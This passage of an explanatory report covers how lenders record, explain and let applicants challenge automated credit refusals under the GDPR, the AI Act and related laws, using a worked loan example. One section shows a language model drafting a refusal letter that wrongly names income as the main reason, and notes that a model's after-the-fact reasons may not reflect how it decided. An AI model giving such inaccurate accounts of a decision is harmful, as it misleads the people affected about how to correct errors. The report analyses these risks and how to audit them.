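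Brandes also examined 25 real statements of reasons from 25 online platforms. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that restricts a user's content must give the user a statement of reasons, and it also submits a version to a public database. The database has a field for explaining why the content broke the rule. No free text explained this in 18 of the 25 statements, or in 24 on a stricter reading. One platform had filled a required field with "VIDE", French for "empty".

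The database format has no fields for four of the ten questions: why the matter was unsettled, what the decision depends on, whether anyone can repeat it and how to challenge it. Only two of the 25 platforms addressed any of these in free text.

These results illustrate a problem but don't measure how common it is. One author designed the schema, the checks and the defects, and the three decisions were invented. A language model coded the 25 statements in a single pass and Brandes checked the coding, but 23 of the statements came from the same day. The law requires the version of a statement sent to the user to explain how to seek redress, so users may have received this explanation even though the public database lacks it. Nobody has tested whether readers do better with a record that answers all ten questions.

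### A record of the refused loan

The questions are nevertheless a useful checklist for a lender. Suppose the lender uses the scorecard, its officers read every application above the cut-off, and one of them refuses this applicant on 11 November 2026. The decision record could look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What did someone ask for? | On 9 November the applicant asked for €8,000 over 48 months. |
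| Why did this need a decision? | The score is above the cut-off, but an officer may approve the loan if the file shows a strength that the score misses. |
| On what material? | Application form, three payslips, credit report of 9 November. Scorecard version 1: start −2.00, debts +0.65, under a year in the job +0.35, income +0.30, clean payment record −0.10. Total −0.80, or 31%. |
| Who decided? | Loan officer 12, after reading the whole file. |
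| Under which rule, and how? | Refuse above 25% unless the file shows such a strength. The applicant has nine years' experience in the same trade, but existing repayments leave too little income for the new instalments. |
| What is the result? | Refusal of this application only. The applicant may apply again at any time. |
| What does it not establish? | That the applicant will default or gave false information. |
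| What does it depend on? | Correct figures for debts, employment and income. If nothing else changes, the estimate falls to 24% on 2 March 2027, after a year in the job. |
| Can someone repeat it? | The score, yes, with the archived scorecard. The officer's judgement, no. |
| How can the applicant challenge it? | By pointing out wrong data, missing evidence or an overlooked strength to the lending review team. |

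The record also needs the time the officer made it, a copy of the letter, and evidence that the letter reached the applicant.

Suppose the applicant replies that the credit report still listed a car loan they had repaid in October. Without that loan, the points for debts fall from +0.65 to +0.30. The correct total is therefore −1.15, or 24%, which is below the cut-off. The applicant can find this mistake because the record lists the debts and their effect on the score, rather than only "31%, refused".

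If the lender automatically refused everyone above 25%, most of the entries would stay the same, but the fourth would state that no human took part. Brandes considers an ordinary event log sufficient when an agreed rule settles a matter mechanically. A lender should not rely on this view for an automatic refusal, because the applicant has not agreed to the rule and can contest the cut-off itself.

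### Reasons written afterwards

An officer can refuse an application in ten seconds and write the reasons three weeks later, after the applicant has complained. Those reasons may have played no part in the decision, even if the officer sincerely believes they did.

Brandes uses a strict rule from American administrative law as a model. Courts judge a federal agency on the grounds it gave when it acted, and the agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not add new ones. This rule does not bind a private lender in Europe, but the lender could adopt it as an internal policy. The officer could then explain in December how they had calculated the applicant's spare income, but could not raise a new objection to the applicant's employer.

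Reasons recorded early can be rationalisations too. An officer who sees "31%" before opening the file may look only for grounds to agree with it. The lender could ask officers to enter a provisional view before the system displays the score, and keep that entry alongside the final decision. This would show whether the score changed the officer's mind, though each application would take a little longer.

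The score calculation is less vulnerable to this objection. If the lender has saved the inputs and the model version, anyone with access can recalculate the score a year later and compare the results, without relying on the officer's memory.

### Gaps in the lender's own log

The lender writes its own records, so it could leave some out. Software can make later changes to the log visible, for example by linking each entry mathematically to the one before it, but this does not reveal a decision that nobody logged.

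*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves for an explicit model that a log written only by the audited party cannot establish that nothing is missing. In the paper's constructed example, a firm states that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a user's confirmation and the mail gateway recorded delivery, but the separate server that issues approvals has no approval on file, which contradicts the firm's claim. If the server had lost its records for that hour, the evidence could neither confirm nor contradict the claim for that email.

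A lender can use the same method without an AI agent. Suppose it claims that officers wrote a note on every application they refused in November. Its system contains 160 notes, but its printing company billed it for 164 refusal letters. The four extra letters contradict the claim if the system worked all month, but if it was down on the day they went out, these records can't show whether officers wrote the missing notes.

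The printing company's records are good evidence because the company earns money for each letter and has no reason to hide any. The supplier's bill for scores could serve the same purpose. Neither can prove that an officer thought carefully about a file. Zhao and colleagues similarly accept that no record in their example can establish what the user understood or intended.

### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

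A lender worried about lawsuits may want to keep every document, click and draft indefinitely. One respondent to Chappidi and colleagues' survey believed that the GDPR and other laws require "endless retention of business activity records".

The GDPR requires nothing of the kind. Its limits on how much personal data a controller may hold and for how long, called data minimisation and storage limitation, are among the principles that the lender must be able to show it follows, so an archive of everything would be evidence against it. Cobbe and colleagues also argue against recording everything, in part because of the risks to privacy. The useful test is whether a reader would need an item to explain, repeat or challenge the decision:

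| Material | How long the lender keeps it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decision record and the data behind the score | Until the applicant can no longer bring a claim | The lender may have to prove that the data were accurate |
| Archived model | As long as any decision record depends on it | Without the model, nobody can repeat the score |
| Video of the officer's screen | The lender makes none | The officer's note serves the purpose with less data |
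| Anonymous counts of refusals and reversals | Several years | They reveal trends and no longer identify anyone |

If the applicant asks for deletion earlier, Article 17 allows the lender to keep what it needs to defend legal claims. The lender should then restrict access to the file and must not use it for marketing, such as selling the applicant a credit card.

Even with a careful retention schedule, someone who suspects discrimination may discover the pattern only after the lender has deleted the individual files, and anonymous counts may be too coarse to confirm it. Keeping the files longer would help that person, but it would also increase the risk of leaks and misuse for thousands of refused applicants who never complained. The lender has to choose a retention period and write down its reasons, as it did for the cut-off.

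### How staff respond to record-keeping

Record-keeping also changes the work it documents. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who managed, built or used algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those 58 considered the changes positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful with customers' details or had begun to take documentation more seriously.

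Twenty-three respondents reported that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One described people making "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets, then reversing the changes after the audit. Chappidi and colleagues list outright falsification as well as less obvious methods, such as adjusting the time of an entry, interpreting events favourably or leaving things out.

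The survey cannot show how common falsified records are. The researchers recruited participants through an online platform. Most participants had no more than five years' experience, and participants reported on their own workplaces. People who falsify records also have little reason to admit it in a questionnaire.

47% of respondents said that their organisation used the records to monitor or improve staff performance, which may explain why employees resist. Suppose the lender logs how long each officer keeps a file open, to prove that the officers' involvement is meaningful. If it then rewards officers for averaging 11 minutes, some will leave files open without reading them, and the logged times will improve even though the reviews have got worse. The lender could avoid this by keeping the times out of bonus decisions and judging reviews by how many deliberately wrong test files the officers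 catch.

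## Explaining a decision and proving that the explanation was given

However careful a lender's internal records are, an applicant who never sees them has only what the lender communicates: a notice on the application form, then the refusal and, if the applicant asks, an answer about how the lender used their data. The law sets different requirements for each, so a lender can meet one and still breach another.

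### What the lender must tell the applicant, and when

Suppose the lender automatically refuses everyone above its 25% cut-off, so the refusal is a solely automated decision. Before it scores an applicant, the lender must disclose that it takes such decisions, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and describe the significance and likely consequences for the applicant. Article 13 of the GDPR imposes this duty for data collected from the applicant, and Article 14 does so for data from elsewhere, such as a credit report. Because there is no score yet, this notice can describe the scoring only in general terms.

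Article 15(1)(h), part of the right of access, uses the same words. But the applicant can invoke it after the refusal, and the lender normally has a month to answer.

A UK lender must also give people information about each such decision without waiting for a request, under Article 22C of the UK GDPR. The ICO's draft guidance requires this information to concern the actual outcome, so repeating the privacy notice is not enough. In its loan example, a person might need to know which data the lender used, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The lender should also say whether data from another controller, such as a credit agency, influenced the decision.

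Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies to decisions based on the output of most stand-alone high-risk systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

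| Communication | Who acts first | Subject | Decisions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice (GDPR Articles 13 and 14) | The lender | How the system works in general | Solely automated, with significant effects |
| Answer to an access request (GDPR Article 15(1)(h)) | The applicant | How the system used this applicant's data | The same |
| Information about a decision (UK Article 22C) | The lender | This outcome and what influenced it | The same |
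| Explanation under AI Act Article 86 | The applicant | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Significant decisions based on most stand-alone high-risk systems, even if a human decided |

Article 86 applies only to the extent that no other EU law provides the same right, and EU or national law can make exceptions to it. The GDPR already gives applicants a right to an explanation when a lender refuses them automatically. Article 86 therefore matters most when a loan officer decides with the help of a score, although other laws, such as the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, may cover some of those cases.

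It is unclear whether Article 86 can be used yet. The regulation that postponed the high-risk rules for credit scoring, published on EUR-Lex, does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so formally the article has applied since August 2026. But the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk, and a lender could argue that no credit-scoring system counts as high-risk until they apply. That is probably the better reading, because Article 86 depends on those rules to determine which systems it covers.

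### A refused phone contract in Austria

The leading judgment on explanations is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) (C-203/22). A mobile operator refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month phone contract with a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. As in *SCHUFA*, the dispute was about what the agency owed the customer, although another company had turned her down.

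CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from disclosing more. It had already sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". On 23 October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that this information did not enable her to understand the score, and that the agency had infringed Article 15(1)(h).

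The decision became final and enforceable, but CK still received no explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, rejected her application, saying the agency had done enough, although the agency had provided nothing new since the judgment. CK then took the matter to the Administrative Court in Vienna.

That court appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information she was given.

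The court had good reason to want such a check. According to the information the agency had given CK, her credit standing was very good, but the profiling behind the refusal had rated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The court asked the Court of Justice for guidance in February 2022 and got an answer on 27 February 2025, more than five years after the decision CK was trying to enforce.

### "Procedure and principles actually applied"

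When the GDPR was new, scholars disagreed about whether it gave people a right to an explanation. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it created only a limited "right to be informed" about how a system works in general. They could point to Article 22(3), which lists human intervention, expressing a view and contesting the decision, but not an explanation. The explanation appears only in recital 71, which *The explanation dialogues* (2025) describes as supporting and elaborating on that list. Also in 2017, Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information about a system's logic is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights. In their view, that amounts to a right to an explanation, whatever it is called.

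The Court reached much the same conclusion as Selbst and Powles. It held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result, because they cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The controller must explain concisely and intelligibly "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, even if the system is complex.

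The judgment applies only to decisions that are solely automated and have significant effects, so it leaves part of the old dispute open. An applicant could not rely on it if an officer had properly considered their file. UK courts do not have to follow the judgment, although Article 22C now gives people in the UK a right to similar information.

The Court rejected two kinds of answer that might look generous. One is simply to send the person a complex mathematical formula. For the refused loan, the formula would be:

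risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* = −2.00 + 0.65 + 0.35 + 0.30 − 0.10 = −0.80

The figures are correct and give 31%, but an applicant cannot tell from them that 0.35 stands for a short time in the current job. The other inadequate answer describes every step in detail. If the lender listed each query to the credit agency, each conversion of a payslip into a monthly figure and each check for missing data, the applicant would have to find the few lines that affected the decision.

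The Court suggested that it may be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed with different data. The lender could write that the applicant's estimated risk would have been 24%, below the cut-off, if they had been in their current job for at least a year. This identifies a decisive factor without any mathematics.

The weakness of this method is that the lender chooses which change to mention. The applicant's estimate would also fall to 24% without the car loan on their credit report. If the lender mentioned only the job, the applicant would be led to wait until March instead of checking the report, as they should. The judgment separately requires an explanation that lets people understand which of their data the controller used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", though a press release is not binding.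 A single example of different data would therefore often not be enough on its own.

The Court did not adopt the Vienna expert's list, so CK did not gain a right to the formula or to a year of other people's scores. The Court did address the contradiction in what the agency had told her. If the agency had withheld the profile it produced for the phone company, CK could obtain that profile through her right of access. The agency also had to explain how it had reached the real result, because an explanation of a different calculation would not describe what it "actually applied".

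### When the controller claims a trade secret

Under the EU's 2016 trade secrets directive, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known in the relevant field, has commercial value because it is secret, and is subject to reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A supplier's complete scorecard, with the points for every possible answer, could meet all three conditions.

According to the CJEU, a controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person seeking the explanation may see. Austrian law had excluded access as a rule where it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR precludes such a provision, because a member state may not fix the result of a case-by-case assessment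 in advance. Under Recital 63, protecting secrets should not lead to a refusal of all information.

The lender can usually explain the refusal without reaching this stage, because the applicant needs to know the four factors that affected their own score, and those factors reveal little about how the scorecard rates other applicants. If the applicant wanted the full scorecard to check whether it disadvantages newcomers, the supplier would have a stronger case for secrecy, and the authority or court would have to decide.

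This procedure works only if the controller has the information. If the supplier also keeps the scorecard secret from the lender, the lender cannot hand it over. Before using any scores, the lender should therefore have a contract that requires the supplier to disclose the scorecard to an authority or court on request.

### Two letters about the same refusal

The lender could send the applicant this letter:

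> Thank you for your application. Our automated system considers many factors, including your finances, employment and credit history. Unfortunately, you do not meet our lending criteria at this time. Our privacy notice explains how we use your data.

It could also send this one:

> We have refused your application of 9 November for a loan of €8,000 over 48 months. Our scoring software made this decision automatically, and no employee reviewed it.
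>
> The software estimated a 31% risk that you would miss three payments. We refuse applications above 25%.
>
> Your existing debts raised the estimate most. They are a car loan and a credit card, both listed in the credit report we obtained on 9 November. Your income, as shown on your three payslips, and the short time since you started your current job on 2 March 2026 also raised it. Your record of paying on time lowered it slightly.
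>
> We would have approved the loan if you had not had the car loan, or if you had been in your job for at least a year.
>
> If any of this is wrong or incomplete, or if you disagree with the decision, you can ask an employee to review it. [Name, telephone number, email address]

Everything in the first letter is true, but the lender could send it to any applicant it refuses. It contains nothing about this applicant that they could check or dispute. The second letter mentions a car loan that the applicant repaid in October, so they can see at once that the credit report was out of date and that the lender refused them because of this mistake.

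The second letter contains no points or mathematics and is also easier to understand than the formula. It identifies the source of each important item, so the applicant knows whether to correct the credit report or the payslips. It still does not justify setting the cut-off at 25%. The applicant might well want that justification, but does not need it to discover the mistake about the car loan.

The GDPR does not expressly require an EU lender to put all of this in the refusal letter, because Article 15(1)(h) applies only when the applicant asks for the information. Sending it straight away is still sensible. The ICO says that incomplete or unclear information can lead people to exercise their other rights unnecessarily, which creates more work for the organisation.

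### What people receive when they ask

Most applicants who receive the first letter would have to request a better explanation. The available research suggests that they could not rely on getting one, though that research predates the 2025 judgment.

Between December 2018 and May 2021, volunteers for *Explaining automated decision-making* (Dexe and colleagues, 2022) cited the GDPR in asking 26 home insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden how they set premiums. Two insurers never replied, and three replied without naming any factor that affected the price. Seventeen named at least one factor, such as age or address, but did not explain how they used it. Only four explained how any factor affected the price. One, a Danish insurer, wrote that it offered lower prices in neighbourhoods with a low risk of burglary.

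The 22 insurers did not necessarily break the law. One Finnish company replied that "[p]ricing is not a decision, but an offer", and another that an employee made the final decision. A Polish company said automation played only a supporting role. If these descriptions were accurate, the duty to explain solely automated decisions might not have applied. It is also debatable whether the price of home insurance affects people significantly enough for the duty to apply.

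The researchers recruited volunteers largely through their own networks and sent each company only one request, so another employee might have answered differently. The seven Swedish replies came from an earlier study, *An Empirical Investigation of the Right to Explanation Under GDPR in Insurance* (Dexe, Ledendal and Franke, 2020), so the two studies do not independently confirm each other. The companies in the earlier study represented 90–95% of the Swedish home insurance market.

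For *The right of access in automated decision-making*, Custers and Heijne (2022) surveyed the data protection authorities of 30 European countries, 21 of which replied, and interviewed seven experts from privacy organisations. They did not send access requests themselves. Only ten respondents answered the question about whether people who request access generally receive a description of how the algorithm works, and seven of them said no. Ten of the 21 authorities reported that controllers invoke intellectual property or trade secrets, but the survey did not ask how often.

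The authorities' answers are second-hand, and the numbers are too small to establish a rate of compliance. Still, both their answers and the insurers' replies indicate that people receive their data more readily than an account of how a company used it.

Complaints about these explanations also seem to have been rare. Among the authorities with statistics on access complaints, Custers and Heijne found only two that mentioned a case about automated decisions. In the Spanish case, a financial company had refused someone a credit card. The authority found that the company's answer to their access request did not explain the logic of the decision or disclose that an automated system had made it, and ordered the company to give a complete answer. People who do not know that software refused them are unlikely to complain that the software was not explained.

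### Four questions of proof

Suppose the applicant claims in court that the lender never explained the refusal. The lender, which bears the burden of proof, needs evidence on four separate questions:

| Question | Evidence | Example for the refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Did the lender produce an explanation? | The text exactly as sent, linked to the version of the model | A copy of the letter, stored with the decision record for scorecard version 1 |
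| Did it reach the applicant? | Time, channel, address and delivery status | An email on 11 November at 14:02, which the mail server accepted |
| Could the applicant understand it? | Comprehension tests with similar people | 44 out of 50 testers knew what to do about a debt listed by mistake |
| Did it match what the system did? | Fidelity checks, which compare the explanation with the actual calculation | Running the archived scorecard again with a year in the job gives 24% |

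The lender has to plan for this evidence when designing the system, because it cannot recreate most of it after a complaint. In *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, Loredan (2026) found no earlier study that examined the right to an explanation in light of Article 25, the duty of data protection by design. That duty is a natural basis for requiring scoring software to save each letter with the inputs it describes. The lender should also save the advance notice as the application form displayed it on 9 November.

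Delivery is the easiest of the four to prove, since email software usually records it automatically. But the entry "refusal letter, 11 November, 14:02, delivered" would be the same for the poor letter and the adequate one. If the log contains only the name of a template that the lender has since rewritten, it cannot even show which words the applicant received. Dun & Bradstreet could have had a perfect delivery log, but the information it sent CK contradicted the assessment that had led to her being refused the contract.

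Article 12 requires information to be intelligible. The lender does not have to prove that the applicant understood the letter, so it can test the wording on other people. It might give the letter to 50 people without financial training and ask what they would do if they had already repaid the car loan. That reveals more than asking whether the letter is clear, because people can misunderstand a letter they find clear. The group should include people still learning the language, and the lender should repeat the test when it changes the wording.

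Fidelity is easy to check for a scorecard. Software can compare every figure and reason in a letter with the decision record and hold back any letter that differs. For the boosted-tree model, the lender would have to change the input presented as decisive, run the model again and check whether the result changes as the letter implies.

If an officer makes the decision, the explanation has to match the officer's reasons as well as the score. Suppose the officer refused the loan because existing repayments left too little income for the new instalments. With a year in the job the score would still fall to 24%, but the officer might have refused anyway. A letter promising that the loan would have been approved would then misdescribe the decision, even though it was right about the model.

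### A letter drafted by a language model

Now suppose the lender has a language model write each letter from the decision record, in a friendly tone and in the applicant's preferred language. For this applicant, it produces the following:

> We could not approve your loan, mainly because your income is too low for the amount you requested. If your salary increases, you are welcome to apply again.

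The lender can prove that this letter exists and arrived, and almost every tester would understand it. But debts added 0.65 to the applicant's score and income only 0.30, so the letter is wrong to give income as the main reason. An applicant who trusts it will ask for a raise and has no reason to mention the repaid car loan. The vague letter would have done less harm, because its reader would know that they had not received an explanation.

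Using a language model also makes the other evidence harder to collect. The language model can write different letters from the same record on different days, so the lender has to save every letter, along with the model's version and instructions. A comprehension test of 50 letters does not guarantee that the next one will be as clear.

The lender can reduce the risk by having ordinary software select the reasons, their order and the figures, so that the language model only words them. Another program can then check the figures in the finished letter, but it might miss a word like "mainly", which makes a claim about the calculation without giving a figure. Someone would therefore have to compare the stated reasons with the points, at least in a sample of letters. With a scorecard, it is simpler for the lender to write one fixed sentence for each factor, test the sentences once and do without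 the language model.

The lender does not have that option if a language model also helped to make the decision, for example by reading the application and recommending refusal. Asking the model for its reasons afterwards produces a second text, which may have little to do with how it produced the first. The lender can test the stated reason by changing the relevant detail in the application and running the model again several times, because the output can vary. If the stated reason was a short time in the job, and the model still recommends refusal when the lender changes this to ten years, that was not the decisive reason. If the lender finds no explanation that passes such a test, it cannot describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, and under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the model's complexity is no excuse.

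## The designated contact for questions and challenges

The better of the two refusal letters ended with a name, a telephone number and an email address. These help the applicant only if whoever answers can do something about the repaid car loan. In their guidance, the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute call for a "designated and capable human point of contact" for people who want to query or contest a decision. A contact is *designated* if the organisation has chosen the person or team in advance and tells people how to reach them. The guidance does not define *capable*.

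The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* lists, as part of the responsibility explanation, whom to contact for a human review. A lender that follows the guidance would therefore give the contact details with the reasons for its decision, not only in a privacy notice.

### The DPO, the complaints desk and the reviewer

Many privacy notices give only the DPO's address. Article 13(1)(b) of the GDPR requires the lender to provide the contact details of any DPO, and Article 38(4) allows people to contact the DPO about any use of their data and about their rights. The applicant may therefore write to the DPO about the refusal. However, the DPO must stay independent of the decisions they monitor, so they can pass the challenge on but cannot approve the loan.

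A general complaints desk deals with rude staff and late bank cards as well as refused loans, and often checks only whether colleagues followed the procedure. In this case they followed it by obtaining a credit report and entering its figures correctly, so a desk that checked nothing else would reject the complaint even though the report was out of date.

The reviewer looks at the case again and can change the outcome. One person can be both contact and reviewer, but the contact has to be easy to reach and the reviewer needs uninterrupted time with the file. If the lender separates the two, the contact must be able to send a case to the reviewer without making the applicant argue for it.

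### What the GDPR requires

Article 12(2) of the GDPR requires a controller to facilitate the exercise of people's rights under Articles 15 to 22, including access, correction and human intervention. Recital 59 adds that people should be able to make requests electronically. A lender that accepted challenges only by registered post would struggle to defend that practice. However, the GDPR does not require a dedicated contact for AI-assisted decisions. Schmude (2025) notes that the GDPR and the Digital Services Act also offer no guidelines for turning their provisions on explanation into concrete system requirements.

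The lack of a dedicated contact matters most if a loan officer took a meaningful part in the refusal. The applicant can still have the record of the car loan corrected under Article 16, but has no right to human intervention under Article 22. The lender could delete the loan from its file, confirm the correction and leave the refusal in place. A capable contact would notice that the correction lowers the estimated risk from 31% to 24% and ask for a new decision.

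### Laws that go further

Three laws add something to this, although none of them combines a named contact, the power to change the decision and a firm deadline:

| Law and decisions covered | Who must be reachable | With what authority | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive, Article 11: decisions about platform workers that an automated system takes or supports | A contact person whom the platform designates | To discuss and clarify the facts, circumstances and reasons | Explanation without undue delay; reply to a request for review within two weeks |
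| Quebec's private-sector privacy act, section 12.1: decisions based exclusively on automated processing | A member of staff | To review the decision | No time limit |
| UK Data Protection Act 2018, section 164A: any suspected breach of the UK GDPR | The controller, but no particular person | None specified | Acknowledgement within 30 days; outcome without undue delay |

The European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. It comes closest to the ICO's wording because it requires the contact person to have "the competence, training and authority necessary" for the job. It also covers decisions that a system only supports, so a platform cannot avoid the duty by having a manager approve them. For serious decisions, such as suspending an account or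 refusing payment, the platform must also give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect.

The contact person has authority only to discuss the decision. A courier who wants a suspension reversed has to ask the platform for a review, which someone else may carry out. Article 11 also excludes workers who count as business users under an earlier EU regulation, who can include self-employed people selling services to consumers through a platform.

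Few workers can rely on any of this yet. All but four member states missed the deadline of 2 December 2026 for writing the directive into national law, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. The four appear to be Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, the countries listed with Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) reported in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law. A directive binds governments but cannot by itself impose duties on a private company, so a courier in Berlin cannot yet use Article 11 to demand a contact person from a delivery app.

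Section 12.1 of Quebec's *Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector* (1993, amended in 2021) requires businesses to let people submit observations to a member of staff "in a position to review the decision". Unlike the GDPR, it has no threshold for how serious the effects must be, so it covers even an automated refusal of a 5% voucher. But it does not apply once a human takes part in the decision, and it sets no deadline for considering the observations. The act also requires businesses to keep the information behind a decision for at least a year, so the reviewer should still be able to check it.

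In the UK, section 164A of the Data Protection Act 2018, which the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* inserted, took effect on 19 June 2026. Under it, a controller must make complaining easy, for example with an online form, make appropriate enquiries and report on progress. The section covers any suspected infringement, whether or not the decision was automated, so it helps applicants whom an officer refused. It helps less if someone's data were correct and they only think a 25% cut-off is too strict, because that is not obviously an infringement.

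According to Privacy World's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 and the new right* (2026), a UK lender that answers an access request, or declines to act on a request such as one for correction, must now tell the person that they can complain to the lender as well as to the regulator. People do not have to complain to the lender first, but in most cases the regulator will consider a complaint only after they have done so, according to Linklaters' *UK updates to privacy notices*. A lender that ignores its complaints mailbox can therefore delay the applicant's access to the regulator.

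### Five tests of a capable contact

A lender could check whether its contact has "competence, training and authority" in practice, and not only in the job description, by testing five parts of capability separately. The standards below are examples, and no law sets them.

| The contact is... | Test | Result the lender should want |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | A tester who has only the refusal letter calls and writes | A person replies within two working days |
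| Informed about the case | The tester gives an application number | The contact can open the letter and decision record during the call |
| Able to explain | The tester asks what raised the estimate to 31% | The contact names the debts first and says where the figures came from |
| Able to halt or refer the decision | The tester reports that a listed debt no longer exists | The lender keeps the application open and a reviewer has the case the same day |
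| Free of penalty | The lender compares the pay and appraisals of staff who refer many cases and staff who refer few | Referring a case costs nobody a bonus |

Halting a decision during a review helps some people more than others. For someone refused a loan, it does little more than keep the application open, so that they do not have to start again. A suspended courier loses income every day, so a contact who can reactivate the account during the review prevents real harm. A platform that suspects fraud will be reluctant to reactivate every account, but it could reactivate those where the only allegation is a low customer rating.

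Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive protects staff who oversee automated decisions from being dismissed or disciplined for doing their job. Article 11 does not repeat this protection for contact persons. If a lender expects its contacts to finish each call in six minutes, they will learn to explain refusals politely and refer almost no cases for review.

People may also fear a penalty for complaining. Simet and Bacciarelli report that drivers in a dozen countries took trips they considered unsafe because they feared that refusing would hurt their ratings and that they could lose their accounts as a result. The same fear may make drivers hesitate to challenge a deduction from their pay. Article 22 of the directive requires governments to protect workers from adverse treatment after a complaint. A lender could reassure applicants by stating in the letter that a challenge does not affect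 future applications, if this is true.

### From the notice to the reviewer

Suppose the lender refused the loan automatically. Its application form of 9 November gives the contact details of the lender and its DPO and discloses the automated scoring. The letter of 11 November names the contact. For UK lenders, the ICO's draft guidance on automated decisions recommends telling people how to challenge a decision at the time they receive it.

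On 16 November the applicant calls to report that they repaid the car loan in October. The contact opens the decision record, asks for proof of the repayment, logs the call as a challenge and sends the case to the reviewer that afternoon. The call counts as a challenge even though the applicant does not cite Article 22 or use the word "contest", because neither is required.

The lender must now act without undue delay and tell the applicant by 16 December, one month after the call, what it has done. Article 12(3) allows two more months, until 16 February 2027, if the complexity and number of requests make this necessary. The lender would have to give its reasons for the extension by 16 December, and checking one repaid loan is unlikely to justify it. If the lender decides not to act, it must explain why by 16 December and tell the applicant that they can complain to the supervisory authority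 and go to court.

The contact should also advise the applicant to write to the credit agency. Otherwise the old loan may stay in the agency's database, and the next lender will see it too.

If a UK lender received the same call and also treated it as a complaint, it would have until 15 December to acknowledge it, one day before the deadline for acting on the challenge itself. The 30-day limit is therefore a poor target for a lender that can acknowledge complaints automatically within a minute. A delivery platform under a national law implementing Article 11 would have to answer a request for review by 30 November.

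### Chatbots, call centres, suppliers and small firms

Under the ICO's *How do we prepare to handle data protection complaints?*, organisations can accept complaints by live chat if people can escalate to a human where needed. A chatbot can therefore take the applicant's details at any hour, but it cannot be the human point of contact. It might also treat a challenge as a question. If the applicant types "I paid off that car loan in October" and gets a link to a page about car loans, the lender has received the challenge and the month has begun, but no employee knows about it. The lender can test for this by sending the chatbot 50 challenges that avoid words such as "complaint" and "review" and counting how many reach a person.

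Staff at an outsourced call centre may answer within seconds but know nothing about the case. If they can only read out the refusal letter, the call centre passes the first of the five tests but fails the next two. Giving 200 call handlers access to every applicant's payslips would fix this but expose far more data than the job requires. It is better to let them see the letter and its main reasons, and book a call with someone at the lender who can open the file. Under UK law, the call centre should forward complaints to the lender, which remains responsible for handling them.

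If a lender's scoring provider is a processor, the lender itself should be the contact for applicants. The provider can explain how it calculated 31%, but it did not choose the 25% cut-off and cannot approve the loan. If the score came from a credit agency that is itself a controller, the applicant has good reason to contact the agency about wrong data. The lender should give the agency's address as well as its own, because the lender still has to answer for the refusal. If the lender and the agency are joint controllers, they need to agree who replies. In the UK, the time limit for a complaint starts when either of them receives it.

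In a lending firm with three employees, the owner may set the cut-off for approval, answer the telephone and review refusals. Quebec's act puts the head of a business in charge of protecting personal information unless they delegate the role in writing, and the business must publish the title and contact details of the person in charge. An applicant who reaches the owner is talking to someone who can change the decision immediately, whereas many customers of large banks never reach such a person. The owner can also check details, such as whether a car loan was repaid, as well as anyone else could.

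The owner is less suited to judging whether their own cut-off is fair, and in the EU cannot also serve as the firm's DPO if it needs one. An applicant who disputes the cut-off may need to go outside the firm, so the letter should include the supervisory authority's address. The ICO's *Handling complaints, a step by step guide*, which advises small organisations, also recommends telling people what will happen at each stage and giving them a point of contact.

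### One contact or several routes

A single contact point is easy to print in a letter and easy for an applicant to find. It also brings related cases together. If twelve people report in one month that the same credit agency still lists their repaid loans, one team will probably notice the pattern, but twelve branch employees who each handle one report would probably miss it. If a challenge goes missing, it is also clear who should have dealt with it.

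A single contact route can fail. A named employee may go on holiday or leave, a telephone line excludes some deaf applicants, and an online form is useless to someone who cannot log in. People also tend to write to whoever they already know, such as the branch employee who helped them apply.

UK guidance combines the two approaches. Some organisations asked during the consultation whether an email address was enough. The ICO replied that one method is enough, but that a complaint sent another way is still valid, according to its *Preparing to receive complaints*. People may complain to any employee, or through social media if the organisation has a presence there.

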